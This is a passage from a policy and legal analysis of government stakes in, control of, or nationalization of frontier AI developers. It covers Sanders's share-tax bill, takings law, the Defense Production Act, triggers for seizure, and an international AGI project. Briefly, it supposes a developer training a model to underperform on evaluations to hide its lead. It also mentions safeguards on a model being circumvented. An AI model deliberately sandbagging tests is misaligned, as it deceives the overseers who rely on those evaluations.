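Some investors who spoke to Axios thought the offer was mainly meant to win favor with the administration. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. These suspicions are reasonable, since the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models.

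### Sanders's bill

Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. In his New York Times op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that the public should own half of these companies because they had built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. He released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026.

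The bill applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, counting related companies together. A laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt, however capable its model. AI business includes data centers, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so the bill covers Nvidia and the cloud providers as well as the frontier developers.

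Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. A company that paid too little would owe enough shares to bring the government's holding to 60%.

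The government would receive half of every class of share, which would prevent founders from keeping control through shares with extra votes. At Anthropic, the government would presumably receive its own copies of the founders' Class F share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special share.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the government's votes and choose as many directors as those votes could elect. The president would appoint the commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections against removal since 2020, which might make the commission less independent.

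The commission's directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so at the expense of profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This would remove the usual weakness of a government board seat, which is that the director owes a duty to the company.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, under Federal Trade Commission supervision. The new AI company could not own, finance or share directors with a business outside AI, and no such business could own it. Alphabet would therefore have to split Gemini from its search engine. But Google's data centers and chips also count as AI business, so they could stay with Gemini. Narechania and Sitaraman's version of structural separation would instead divide the cloud business from the models.

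The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, partly on direct payments to the public. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that this would come to more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is right, but the money would have to come from dividends because Sanders does not want the fund to sell its shares. The companies would need to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends, half to the fund and half to other shareholders. Sanders has acknowledged that many of the companies are not yet profitable.

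Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although Sanders could reintroduce it.

### Whether a tax paid in shares is a taking

In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that the plan is a taking and so requires just compensation, because stock is private property and confiscating property outright is the clearest kind of taking. In his view, the plan would be a taking even though the owners would keep half. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable company's equipment on a small part of a roof.

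Somin also thinks that calling the transfer a tax changes nothing. If it did, the government could take over a house by demanding the right to use the land as a tax. An ordinary tax takes some of the money that property earns or is worth, whereas Sanders openly wants control of the companies.

The bill's text, which Sanders released after Somin wrote, gives its defenders a better answer than the op-ed did. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and every tax takes property without compensation. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court treated it as beyond dispute that taxes are not takings. The bill calls its tax an excise, meaning a tax on an activity, and in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911) the Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation. A high rate does not necessarily invalidate a tax either. In 1904 the Court upheld a federal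 tax on yellow margarine despite the argument that it would destroy the trade.

The defenders can add that nobody would have to surrender a share, because the company would issue new ones. Existing shareholders would lose value through dilution, as they would if Congress raised the corporate income tax.

The argument that the government could demand half the votes in a company as a tax is respectable, but it would probably fail. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal program was a taking because it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The Court reached this result even though the government could have limited raisin sales by regulation without paying compensation. Officials did not call the raisin requirement a tax, but a demand for exactly half the votes in a company, with no option to pay in cash, still looks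 more like that requirement than like an income tax.

A cash option would make the bill much safer in court, but the companies that could afford to pay would keep all their votes, and Sanders would lose the control he wants. Sanders also tends to describe the bill as a tax on owning stock, a description its defenders have to avoid. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has treated taxes on personal property as direct. Dividing the tax that way would be unworkable because AI shareholders are concentrated in a few states.

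If the companies won, the government would have to pay for its half. At Sanders's valuation, that would cost $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

### A government that gains from monopoly

A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to want it to dominate. Axios makes a milder claim about Trump's plan, that the government would have an incentive to help the companies grow. Kalash worries that a government with a stake in a company cannot regulate it neutrally, as does DeHaven, whom Leddy quotes.

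The size of the incentive depends on the design of the stake. Suppose that three competing developers make combined pre-tax profits of $100 billion a year, and that one of them would make $300 billion as a monopolist. Corporate income tax, at 21%, already makes the government $42 billion a year better off under the monopoly. If the government also held a 5% stake in all three companies, its share of after-tax profits would add about $8 billion to that difference, while a 50% stake would add $79 billion.

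The objection is therefore fairly weak against small, equal stakes in every company, but strong against Sanders's bill and against a stake in one company alone. If only OpenAI gave up 5%, the government would profit whenever OpenAI took a customer from Anthropic, even if total profits stayed the same.

Sanders's bill directs the commission to promote fair competition and public safety. But the public would receive checks whose size depended on the companies' dividends, and voters who had come to rely on the money might punish a politician who wanted to break up the most profitable company.

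Common ownership could also weaken competition among the companies. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the government's directors in every company have the same goals. The ban might also defeat Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down, because voting for a slowdown at every company at once looks very much like coordination.

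The US Steel golden share pays no dividend, so it avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a government earns dividends from a company it wants to restrain. A government that wants to restrain a leading AI developer would do better to hold vetoes and collect its share of the profits through taxes.

### Vetoes aimed at control by one firm

No government appears to have designed a golden share to stop a single firm from controlling transformative AI. The table lists examples of decisions such a share could cover and, for each, the closest disclosed term at U.S. Steel.

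| The developer would need consent to | Closest US Steel veto |
|---|---|
| Copy or license the weights of its strongest models to anyone outside the company, or store them abroad | Transferring production or jobs abroad |
| Merge with another developer, buy it or hire most of its staff | Mergers and material purchases of American competitors |
| Sign contracts that stop suppliers from selling compute to rivals | None |
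| Use a model internally for more than 30 days without disclosing it, if the model is well ahead of anything on sale | None |
| Let AI systems take over most of the work of designing their successors | None |
| Give a few executives access to the strongest model that nobody else can monitor | None |

Apart from mergers, an ordinary golden share covers almost nothing on this list. Governments have mostly used these shares to stop a company from shrinking, leaving the country or falling into foreign hands. A developer might extend its lead without doing any of these things or buying a competitor. The veto on moving production abroad would also fit badly, because a company can send a copy of its weights overseas while keeping the original in the United States.

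The holder would also need much better information. Everybody in Granite City knew the plant was going to stop work, but an outsider cannot see a company using an unreleased model. The share would have to come with a right to inspect records of computing use and to test internal models. Intel's arrangement gives the government no information rights. Somebody would also have to define "well ahead", perhaps as a fixed margin on tests that an independent evaluator runs.

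Making forbidden acts void would help with mergers and contracts, which exist only because the law recognizes them. It would do nothing about weights somebody has already copied or a model the company has already trained. Warrants like Intel's could add a penalty by letting the government buy a large block of voting shares for a dollar each if, for example, the developer hid a model. But a court would still have to make the company honor the warrants, and executives who were sure of a decisive lead might not care much who owned the shares.

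Choosing who holds the golden share is almost as important as choosing which vetoes it carries. A president who personally controlled all six vetoes could trade consent for favors, such as private access to the strongest model. A commission with fixed terms and published decisions would be safer but slower.

The government would also have to persuade a developer to issue the share, or pass a law requiring it. It persuaded U.S. Steel by permitting a merger and Intel by providing money. It could offer an AI developer federal contracts or faster approval to release new models. These offers might work while several companies are competing for customers, but they would matter much less to Firm A, which does not want to release its best model.

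## Nationalization and the events that could set it off

If a developer refuses to issue a golden share, the government could try to take control without its consent. Supporters of this step start from two quite different positions.

### The case for a state takeover

National security is one argument for nationalization. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence under way by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that a start-up could keep its model weights from Chinese spies. He also thought that superintelligence, like a nuclear weapon, needs a chain of command that does not end with a company's chief executive.

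The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* draws a similar argument from Mythos. A developer that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has "conceded the central premise behind state control", which is that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. This is a good reason for the government to have a say in who gets such a model, but a weaker reason for it to own the company.

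Ackerman makes a democratic case. He objects to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says that under the bill, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He argues that the public has "no visibility into the labs" and has to wonder whether they are "building an extinction machine or simply engaged in now-routine fraud".

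The first complaint is a little unfair, because victims of harms too small to meet the threshold for blocking a model in advance could still sue. The second is harder to answer. Ackerman cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and outsiders cannot check such an estimate. But inspectors with legal powers could give the public much of the missing information while the companies stayed private.

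### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization leaves the company in private hands, while the government gains control through contracts, legal orders and officials who work inside it. The Cairo Review expects the United States to go through three stages:

1. Visibility: developers report their large training runs and let the government test their models.
2. Conditional permission: the government has a say over some training runs, releases and customers.
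3. Operational integration: developers do classified work in secure facilities, and the government directs part of their computing capacity.

It expects outright seizure only after a crisis, or if these stages fail to give the government what it wants.

The first stage is partly in place. An executive order in 2026 created a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to a model before release. The second stage may have begun too. In mid-2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5 because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. The Cairo Review notes that nobody could say clearly who had the authority to decide.

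A large practical advantage of soft nationalization is that researchers are more likely to stay. A government that seized a laboratory and lost its staff would soon have an outdated model. The Cairo Review suggests that this worry restrains even China, which could seize a laboratory much more easily but mostly steers private firms through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of compute.

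However, soft nationalization could strengthen a dominant firm instead of checking it. An agency that gets early access to the best model and builds its own systems around it has little reason to help the second-best developer catch up.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

In September 2026 President Trump said the government could already rein in dangerous AI using the Defense Production Act (DPA) and other national security laws. Experts warn that nobody has tested such tools on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

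Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry toward military needs. Its strongest powers are in Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains how far each one goes:

- **Priority.** The government can have its orders filled before anyone else's. This power is well established. An AI company would have to serve the government first, with the same product that other customers get.
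- **Compelled contracts.** The president can require a capable company to accept an order. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers products that the company does not normally make. The regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.
- **Allocation.** The president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War.

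A Defense Production Act (DPA) order to retrain a model would be hard to defend. Rozenshtein thinks that a retrained model looks like a new product, and that a developer could claim its training choices as protected speech. Disobeying a DPA order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. The threat of an order alone may change a company's behavior, although the Pentagon apparently dropped such a threat in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, according to Lawfare.

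None of these powers makes the government an owner. The original Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Firm A could refuse to hand over its best model, arguing that it does not supply that model to anyone. The allocation power looks more useful, because a president might use it to assign part of Firm A's data centers to other work, which would slow its research. But judges have almost never had to decide how far this power extends.

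Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, their safety tests and the security of their weights, in an order that Trump later rescinded. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that Biden exceeded the Act's purpose, which is to secure supplies for national defense. Others object that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, but *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) finds this objection legally dubious. That assessment seems right, because Title VII expressly covers reports, records and inspections. Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust law, which might cover some of the safety cooperation for which developers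 have sought an exemption.

The Act might not be in force when a president needs it. Most of it lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending law, extends it only to December 11, 2026. A House bill would renew it for five years but limit the Title I priority powers to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved that bill 41 to 0.

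### Emergency powers and the steel mills

After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This could cut a developer off from foreign investors or customers, but the act does not let the president confiscate an American company. Judges have also become less willing to find sweeping powers in vague wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

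Bullock and colleagues mention a more obscure power, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency. They think a president is unlikely to use it. The section is mainly about radio stations and devices that could serve as navigational aids, so a judge might well refuse to apply it to a data center.

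A president might then claim that the Constitution itself allows a seizure. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman had ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. The companies sued at once. Eight weeks after the seizure, the Court ruled against Truman six to three, and the government returned the mills.

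Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential action into three groups. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has shown that it disagrees. A president who seized an AI company on his own authority would be in the second or third group, since Congress deliberately let the DPA's requisition power expire.

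One seizure statute from that period, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. But it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the military or the atomic program. A general-purpose model is not exclusive to the military, and it may not count as an article.

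*Youngstown* might protect an AI company less well than it protected the steelmakers. Truman returned the mills he had seized, but a government that held a developer's computers for eight weeks could return all of them and keep a copy of the weights.

### What just compensation would cost

Eminent domain, the government's power to take property in return for just compensation, extends to company shares and trade secrets as well as land. But a federal official needs authority from Congress to use it, so a president cannot use it to avoid the limits set by *Youngstown*.

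The usual measure of compensation is market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. For a business, this can include the value of its customers and reputation. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the Army had to pay for the customers an Omaha laundry lost when the Army took it over during World War II.

The value of a leading AI developer depends heavily on what it might become. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a company will turn into a monopolist worth $20 trillion, and expect it to be worth $500 billion otherwise. Ignoring interest and risk, the market value is:

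0.1 × $20 trillion + 0.9 × $0.5 trillion = $2.45 trillion

If the government instead waits until the company is clearly pulling ahead of its competitors and the chance of monopoly reaches 80%, the same calculation gives a cost of $16.1 trillion, more than two years of federal spending. The government would therefore pay much more for a takeover if it waited for better evidence that one is necessary.

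The government could argue that the public should not have to pay for a future monopoly. *Trinko* weakens this argument because it treats monopoly prices as the lawful reward of a company that won fairly. Congress could first tax or regulate monopoly profits, which would lower the company's market value. But if it did so just before a seizure, the owners would say it was only trying to reduce their compensation, and courts generally ignore price changes caused by the taking itself.

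A better argument for lower compensation is that the government should not have to pay for value created by its own demand. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay the part of a tugboat's price that came from its own urgent wartime need for tugs. If much of a developer's value came from the military's need for its models, a court might exclude that part from the compensation. Separating it from the rest would take years of expert testimony.

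Anthropic has a share price, while OpenAI has only the prices that investors pay in private deals. Google's AI business has no separate price because investors can buy it only as part of Alphabet.

The government might save money by taking only a copy of the weights. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights are probably protected only as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognized as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Publishing a trade secret may destroy its whole value, but if officials kept the copy secret and did not compete with the company, the owners' loss might be small. However, the company would still have its best model and could keep improving it.

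Musser's article is about rules that force companies to disclose information, but one of its suggestions would suit a nationalization statute. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted a requirement that companies arbitrate compensation disputes before going to court. Congress could impose the same requirement for AI, so that a dispute over trillions of dollars would not delay the transfer. Musser also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency. The usual examples involve destroying property, such as oil depots, before an enemy arrives, and a court would be unlikely to extend this exception to a company that the government meant to keep running.

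### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

A new statute authorizing nationalization would put a president's action in Jackson's strongest category. Congress has passed a law on this scale once before, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. It put nearly all of atomic energy under the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body that took over the Army's wartime bomb project on January 1, 1947.

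The Act made the government the only lawful owner of fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and required it to pay just compensation to anyone who already had some. Only the commission could own plants that produced the material, except for small research facilities. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to transfer the ore.

The Act also abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and compensated the patent holders. Inventors could still patent other uses of atomic energy, but the commission could require them to license an important patent for a reasonable royalty. Information about weapons and the production of fissionable material became secret as soon as it existed, whoever had discovered it.

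Even then, the government owned the facilities but had contractors run some of them. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

Congress reopened the nuclear industry to private owners with a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, so secrecy had not preserved the American monopoly. The Eisenhower administration wanted private money for nuclear power stations and hoped to share civilian technology with allies before other countries did. Companies could now own reactors under license and hold ordinary patents on civilian inventions. The government still owned the fuel and supplied it to the companies until Congress allowed private ownership of fuel in 1964. Patents on atomic weapons are still forbidden.

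The 1946 Act is good evidence that Congress can take over a whole technology, but Congress had a much easier task in 1946. The government had already paid for the plants, so there were no shareholders to buy out or customers to upset. Plutonium is also difficult to make and fairly easy to track, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a few hard drives. A similar law for AI would probably have to focus on chips and data centers. Congress also took almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima to pass the Act, and a firm whose research was accelerating could gain a great deal in that time.

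### The triggers on offer

No country appears to have a law that specifies when the state would take over an AI developer. The closest American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing and fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. According to the text on congress.wiki, the department would also prepare options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

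That wording would trigger planning, but Congress would still have to act on the plan. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the reference to nationalization as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously. The bill has not advanced since it was introduced in September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Cairo Review found similar wording in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and interprets it as early contingency planning.

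*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, comes closer to a legal threshold, although crossing it would trigger a ban rather than nationalization. One part of its definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already do this. The other part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability no evaluator could safely test in full.

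The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington toward a takeover without any formal rule:

- A model passes a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology.
- The government learns too late about a major training run or a jump in capability.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models.
- A rival country makes a breakthrough or uses frontier models in a way that threatens the American lead.

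All four events are threats to the state, and none depends on how far one company is ahead of the others. If three developers passed a danger threshold in the same month, a government that seized and merged them would create a single controller where there had been none. A trigger meant to address control by one firm has to be based on that firm's lead over everyone else.

### Measuring a dangerous lead

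Evaluators could compare the leader's scores with its closest rival's on a fixed set of benchmarks. This is easy for released models, but the law would need to require access to internal ones. The leader could understate its lead by training a model to do badly on the tests or by hiding its best system from the evaluators. Once two models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be close even if their abilities differ widely. In court, the company would ask why the agency had chosen these tests, and could point to evaluators who rank the models differently.

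A company's **share of the world's compute** is easier to observe. Large data centers are visible from space and use a great deal of electricity, and chipmakers keep sales records. A company could hide some of its capacity by renting through subsidiaries or building abroad, but probably not most of it. The figure would also hold up fairly well in court because accountants and engineers could check it. But it may be the wrong thing to measure. A company with 30% of the world's compute that uses a tenth of it for research has less research compute than a company with 10% that uses half. Better algorithms could also put a firm far ahead without extra chips.

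**Share of economic output** would mean a company's sales or profits as a percentage of the economy. Auditors already check these figures, and judges are used to them. But, like the windfall clause, this trigger could miss Firm A. For most other companies, it would apply only after they had made money from their lead, when seizure would be most expensive and perhaps no longer possible.

The most relevant measure is how much AI research a company has automated, because this automation could turn a six-month lead into a permanent one. It is also the hardest measure to define. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide if people still choose the experiments, and a company could appear less automated by having a person nominally approve every decision. Inspectors might do better to measure how much research slows down when staff work without their AI systems for a week, but companies would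 hate this test, and experts would disagree about the results.

No single measure is good enough to justify nationalizing a company, so a sensible law would probably use two steps. First, a high share of compute, which is easy to prove, would give inspectors access to the company's internal models and research records. An expert body could then decide, after a hearing, whether the company's lead was becoming decisive. That finding should allow, but not require, the government to act, since a requirement would force it to seize a company even when doing so would make things worse.

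### Hiding results and racing past the line

If companies know what would trigger nationalization, they have a reason to stay just below that threshold, or to appear to. A developer might delay a test, split a project between two subsidiaries or tell researchers not to write down what they find. The government would then know less than it would have without the law.

The temptation to hide results depends partly on compensation. Shareholders who expect the full market price would lose little from a seizure, so they have little reason to risk prosecution by hiding results, but they have much more reason if they expect only half. Founders who care more about running the company than about money may hide results whatever the price. Staff could report the concealment, and a law that rewarded and protected those who did would make it risky to involve hundreds of engineers in it. This safeguard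 would weaken as AI took over the engineers' work.

A vague threshold for nationalization would be harder to game, but it would also make a seizure look arbitrary to a judge and worry companies that were far from meeting it.

If the trigger for nationalization were the gap between companies, the leader could avoid seizure by licensing its methods to competitors and letting them catch up, which would largely achieve the law's purpose. It might also slow down. Licensing would not help the leader under an absolute threshold, because sharing a capability does not remove it.

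The danger of a race is more serious. Suppose the government may act once a lead reaches six months, and hearings and appeals take another nine. If the leader's capability doubles every three months, the model the government seizes will be eight times as capable as the one that set off the trigger. A company that expected the law to be unenforceable against it by then would have a strong incentive to move as fast as possible during those nine months. Congress could remove much of that incentive by letting the government suspend the company's largest training runs on the day the trigger is met, with ownership settled afterwards.

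## An international joint venture

Nationalization would put the leading AI system under one government, and a president with sole command of it could be as dangerous as a chief executive. Supporters of an international joint venture think no single firm or country should own such a system, and want several governments to own it together, each with enough power to stop another from taking it over. A joint venture goes further than Bostrom's open global investment proposal, which would leave the developers private.

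The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a research note from January 2026. It proposes that a group of democracies led by the United States build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, including the best experts. It calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

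### The case for a shared monopoly

Forethought openly wants a monopoly. It thinks most of the benefit would come from two features of the project: nobody else would be developing AGI, at least for a while, and the leading country could not use the project to become a dictatorship. A sole developer could stop for a few months when AI began to speed up AI research, without fear that a competitor would overtake it. It could also ban especially dangerous uses and protect the model weights more easily. A joint pause by today's companies raises the antitrust problems that led them to request an exemption, but a single project would have no competitors to reach an agreement with.

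The project would get its lead by spending more. Forethought suggests training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. By Goldstein and Salib's figure, better training methods halve costs about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor with a fixed budget would need roughly 13 months to make up a threefold difference and 27 months to make up a tenfold one. This assumes that the competitor learns the same methods and does not raise its spending, though China might well raise its own.

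Larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, which Forethought would accept in return for more control over the pace later. This is a gamble, because the members would then have to slow down. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments that had just spent that much might be impatient for results.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why governments should own the project. The board of the first AGI project would decide whom the AI obeys. If the AI improved very quickly, the board might gain enough of an advantage to become, in effect, a world government. Company boards are not designed to hold political power, and a chief executive with such a system might outwit the directors or ignore them. A government could also become authoritarian, but its partners in a joint project could resist.

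According to the same paper, a private company is less likely to get that far than a government project, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over by force. If so, a joint venture mainly serves to restrain the government that takes over the company, and does less to restrain the company itself.

### How Intelsat worked

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The paper traces Intelsat's origins partly to fear of a private monopoly. AT&T, which handled most American telephone service and almost all international calls from the United States, told the Federal Communications Commission in the summer of 1960 that it planned a global satellite system. Its customers were mostly in America and Europe, but officials wanted to reach developing countries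 and win them over from the Soviet Union. The State Department also did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a sensitive subject.

Congress responded with the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which created a private company called Comsat. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the other half. Each group had six directors, and the president appointed three more. AT&T bought about 29% of the company, so it received part of the new business instead of the monopoly it had planned.

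In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Comsat cast the American votes, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Voting power depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on the votes of new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%. It could therefore block any decision, but 14 kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. On certain subjects, including budgets, contracts and launches,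 the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead without Europe. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. The negotiations had taken only two years, partly because few countries took part and partly because they postponed the hardest questions. In exchange for favorable initial terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Comsat had lost management of the system by 1979, and members found it easier to set up their own regional networks. Competition from those networks, and later from fiber-optic cables, reduced Intelsat's importance, and its members privatized it in 2001.

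Intelsat is a good precedent in one respect, which is that the US government saw a leading company, AT&T, heading for control of an important technology and created an international body before it got there. However, the government had unusual leverage over AT&T because it controlled all the American rockets, whereas AI developers already have their chips and need nobody's permission to switch them on.

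Intelsat's promise to renegotiate may also be harder to repeat for AI. Forethought's draft treaty would also be interim, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat when its technical advantage was shrinking. If its advantage in AI were growing, it would have little reason to accept 40% of the vote, and Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade.

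### Members and the training ban

The nine founding members of the project would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it off the list to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares as ordinary members.

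| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, free of charge | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% |

Only countries would have votes. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had verifiably not trained very large models without permission and had not attacked a member. It would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these conditions would lose all trade in AI and in products that AI had developed.

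Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the line at 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold in Sanders's bill. A company could exceed it with the project's approval, but inspectors would have to verify that the new model was not learning to automate AI research. The idea, explained in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities and leave companies free to develop useful ones. Automated research is the right target, but Forethought is unsure whether dangerous abilities can technically be separated from useful ones, and a model that is very good at programming will probably be good at programming AI.

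The project would contract the work out to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of hiring thousands of its own engineers. It would own the models those companies produced.

### One vote, worked through

Suppose that the United States wants to deploy a new model, and that Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands consider it unsafe.

Most decisions in the project need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52% of the votes. According to the main proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Major decisions include deploying a model, choosing the contractor, releasing weights, setting limits on the principles that guide the model's behavior, and amending the treaty.

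If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, each has 1.875% of the votes. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand support the Americans, which gives:

52% + (4 × 1.875%) = 59.5%

The Americans need another 7.2 percentage points to reach two-thirds, and they might get them from countries that bought shares later. But only five founders agree, so four countries with 7.5% of the votes still block the proposal, even though the United States has 52%.

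The draft treaty at the end of the same note omits the six-founder requirement. Under that version the United States would win this vote, possibly without any partners. Companies may own shares but not vote, and the draft does not settle whether their shares still count toward the total. If companies bought the entire 23% and their shares were excluded, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. It could have the same share at the beginning, before the project had sold any of the 23%. The founders' separate consent is therefore the most important limit on American power in the plan, and it should be in the treaty.

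The word "deploy" also needs a definition. If it means only releasing a model to outsiders, the United States could order the project to use an unreleased model to design the next one, as Firm A does. Its partners could not outvote the United States, since ordinary decisions need only a simple majority.

### Split keys and kill switches

Voting rules do not help if the United States stops obeying them. Half of the project's data centers would be on American soil, and a president might seize them once the project had built AGI. Forethought suggests two physical safeguards.

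The first is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, so that any six could unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, mentions a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, and six points determine a curve of this form:

y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴ + fx⁵

The project would choose at random one such curve whose height at x = 0, *a*, is the key. Each of the nine founders would receive a different point on the curve. Any six could combine their points, work out the curve and read off the key. Five would learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their five points.

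This protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and a government that controlled the building might copy them then. Chips that keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor would make copying harder, though few engineers would guarantee them against a state with unlimited physical access. The keys also aren't weighted as the votes are, so six of the smaller founders could unlock the model without the United States. Washington would presumably insist that its key always be required.

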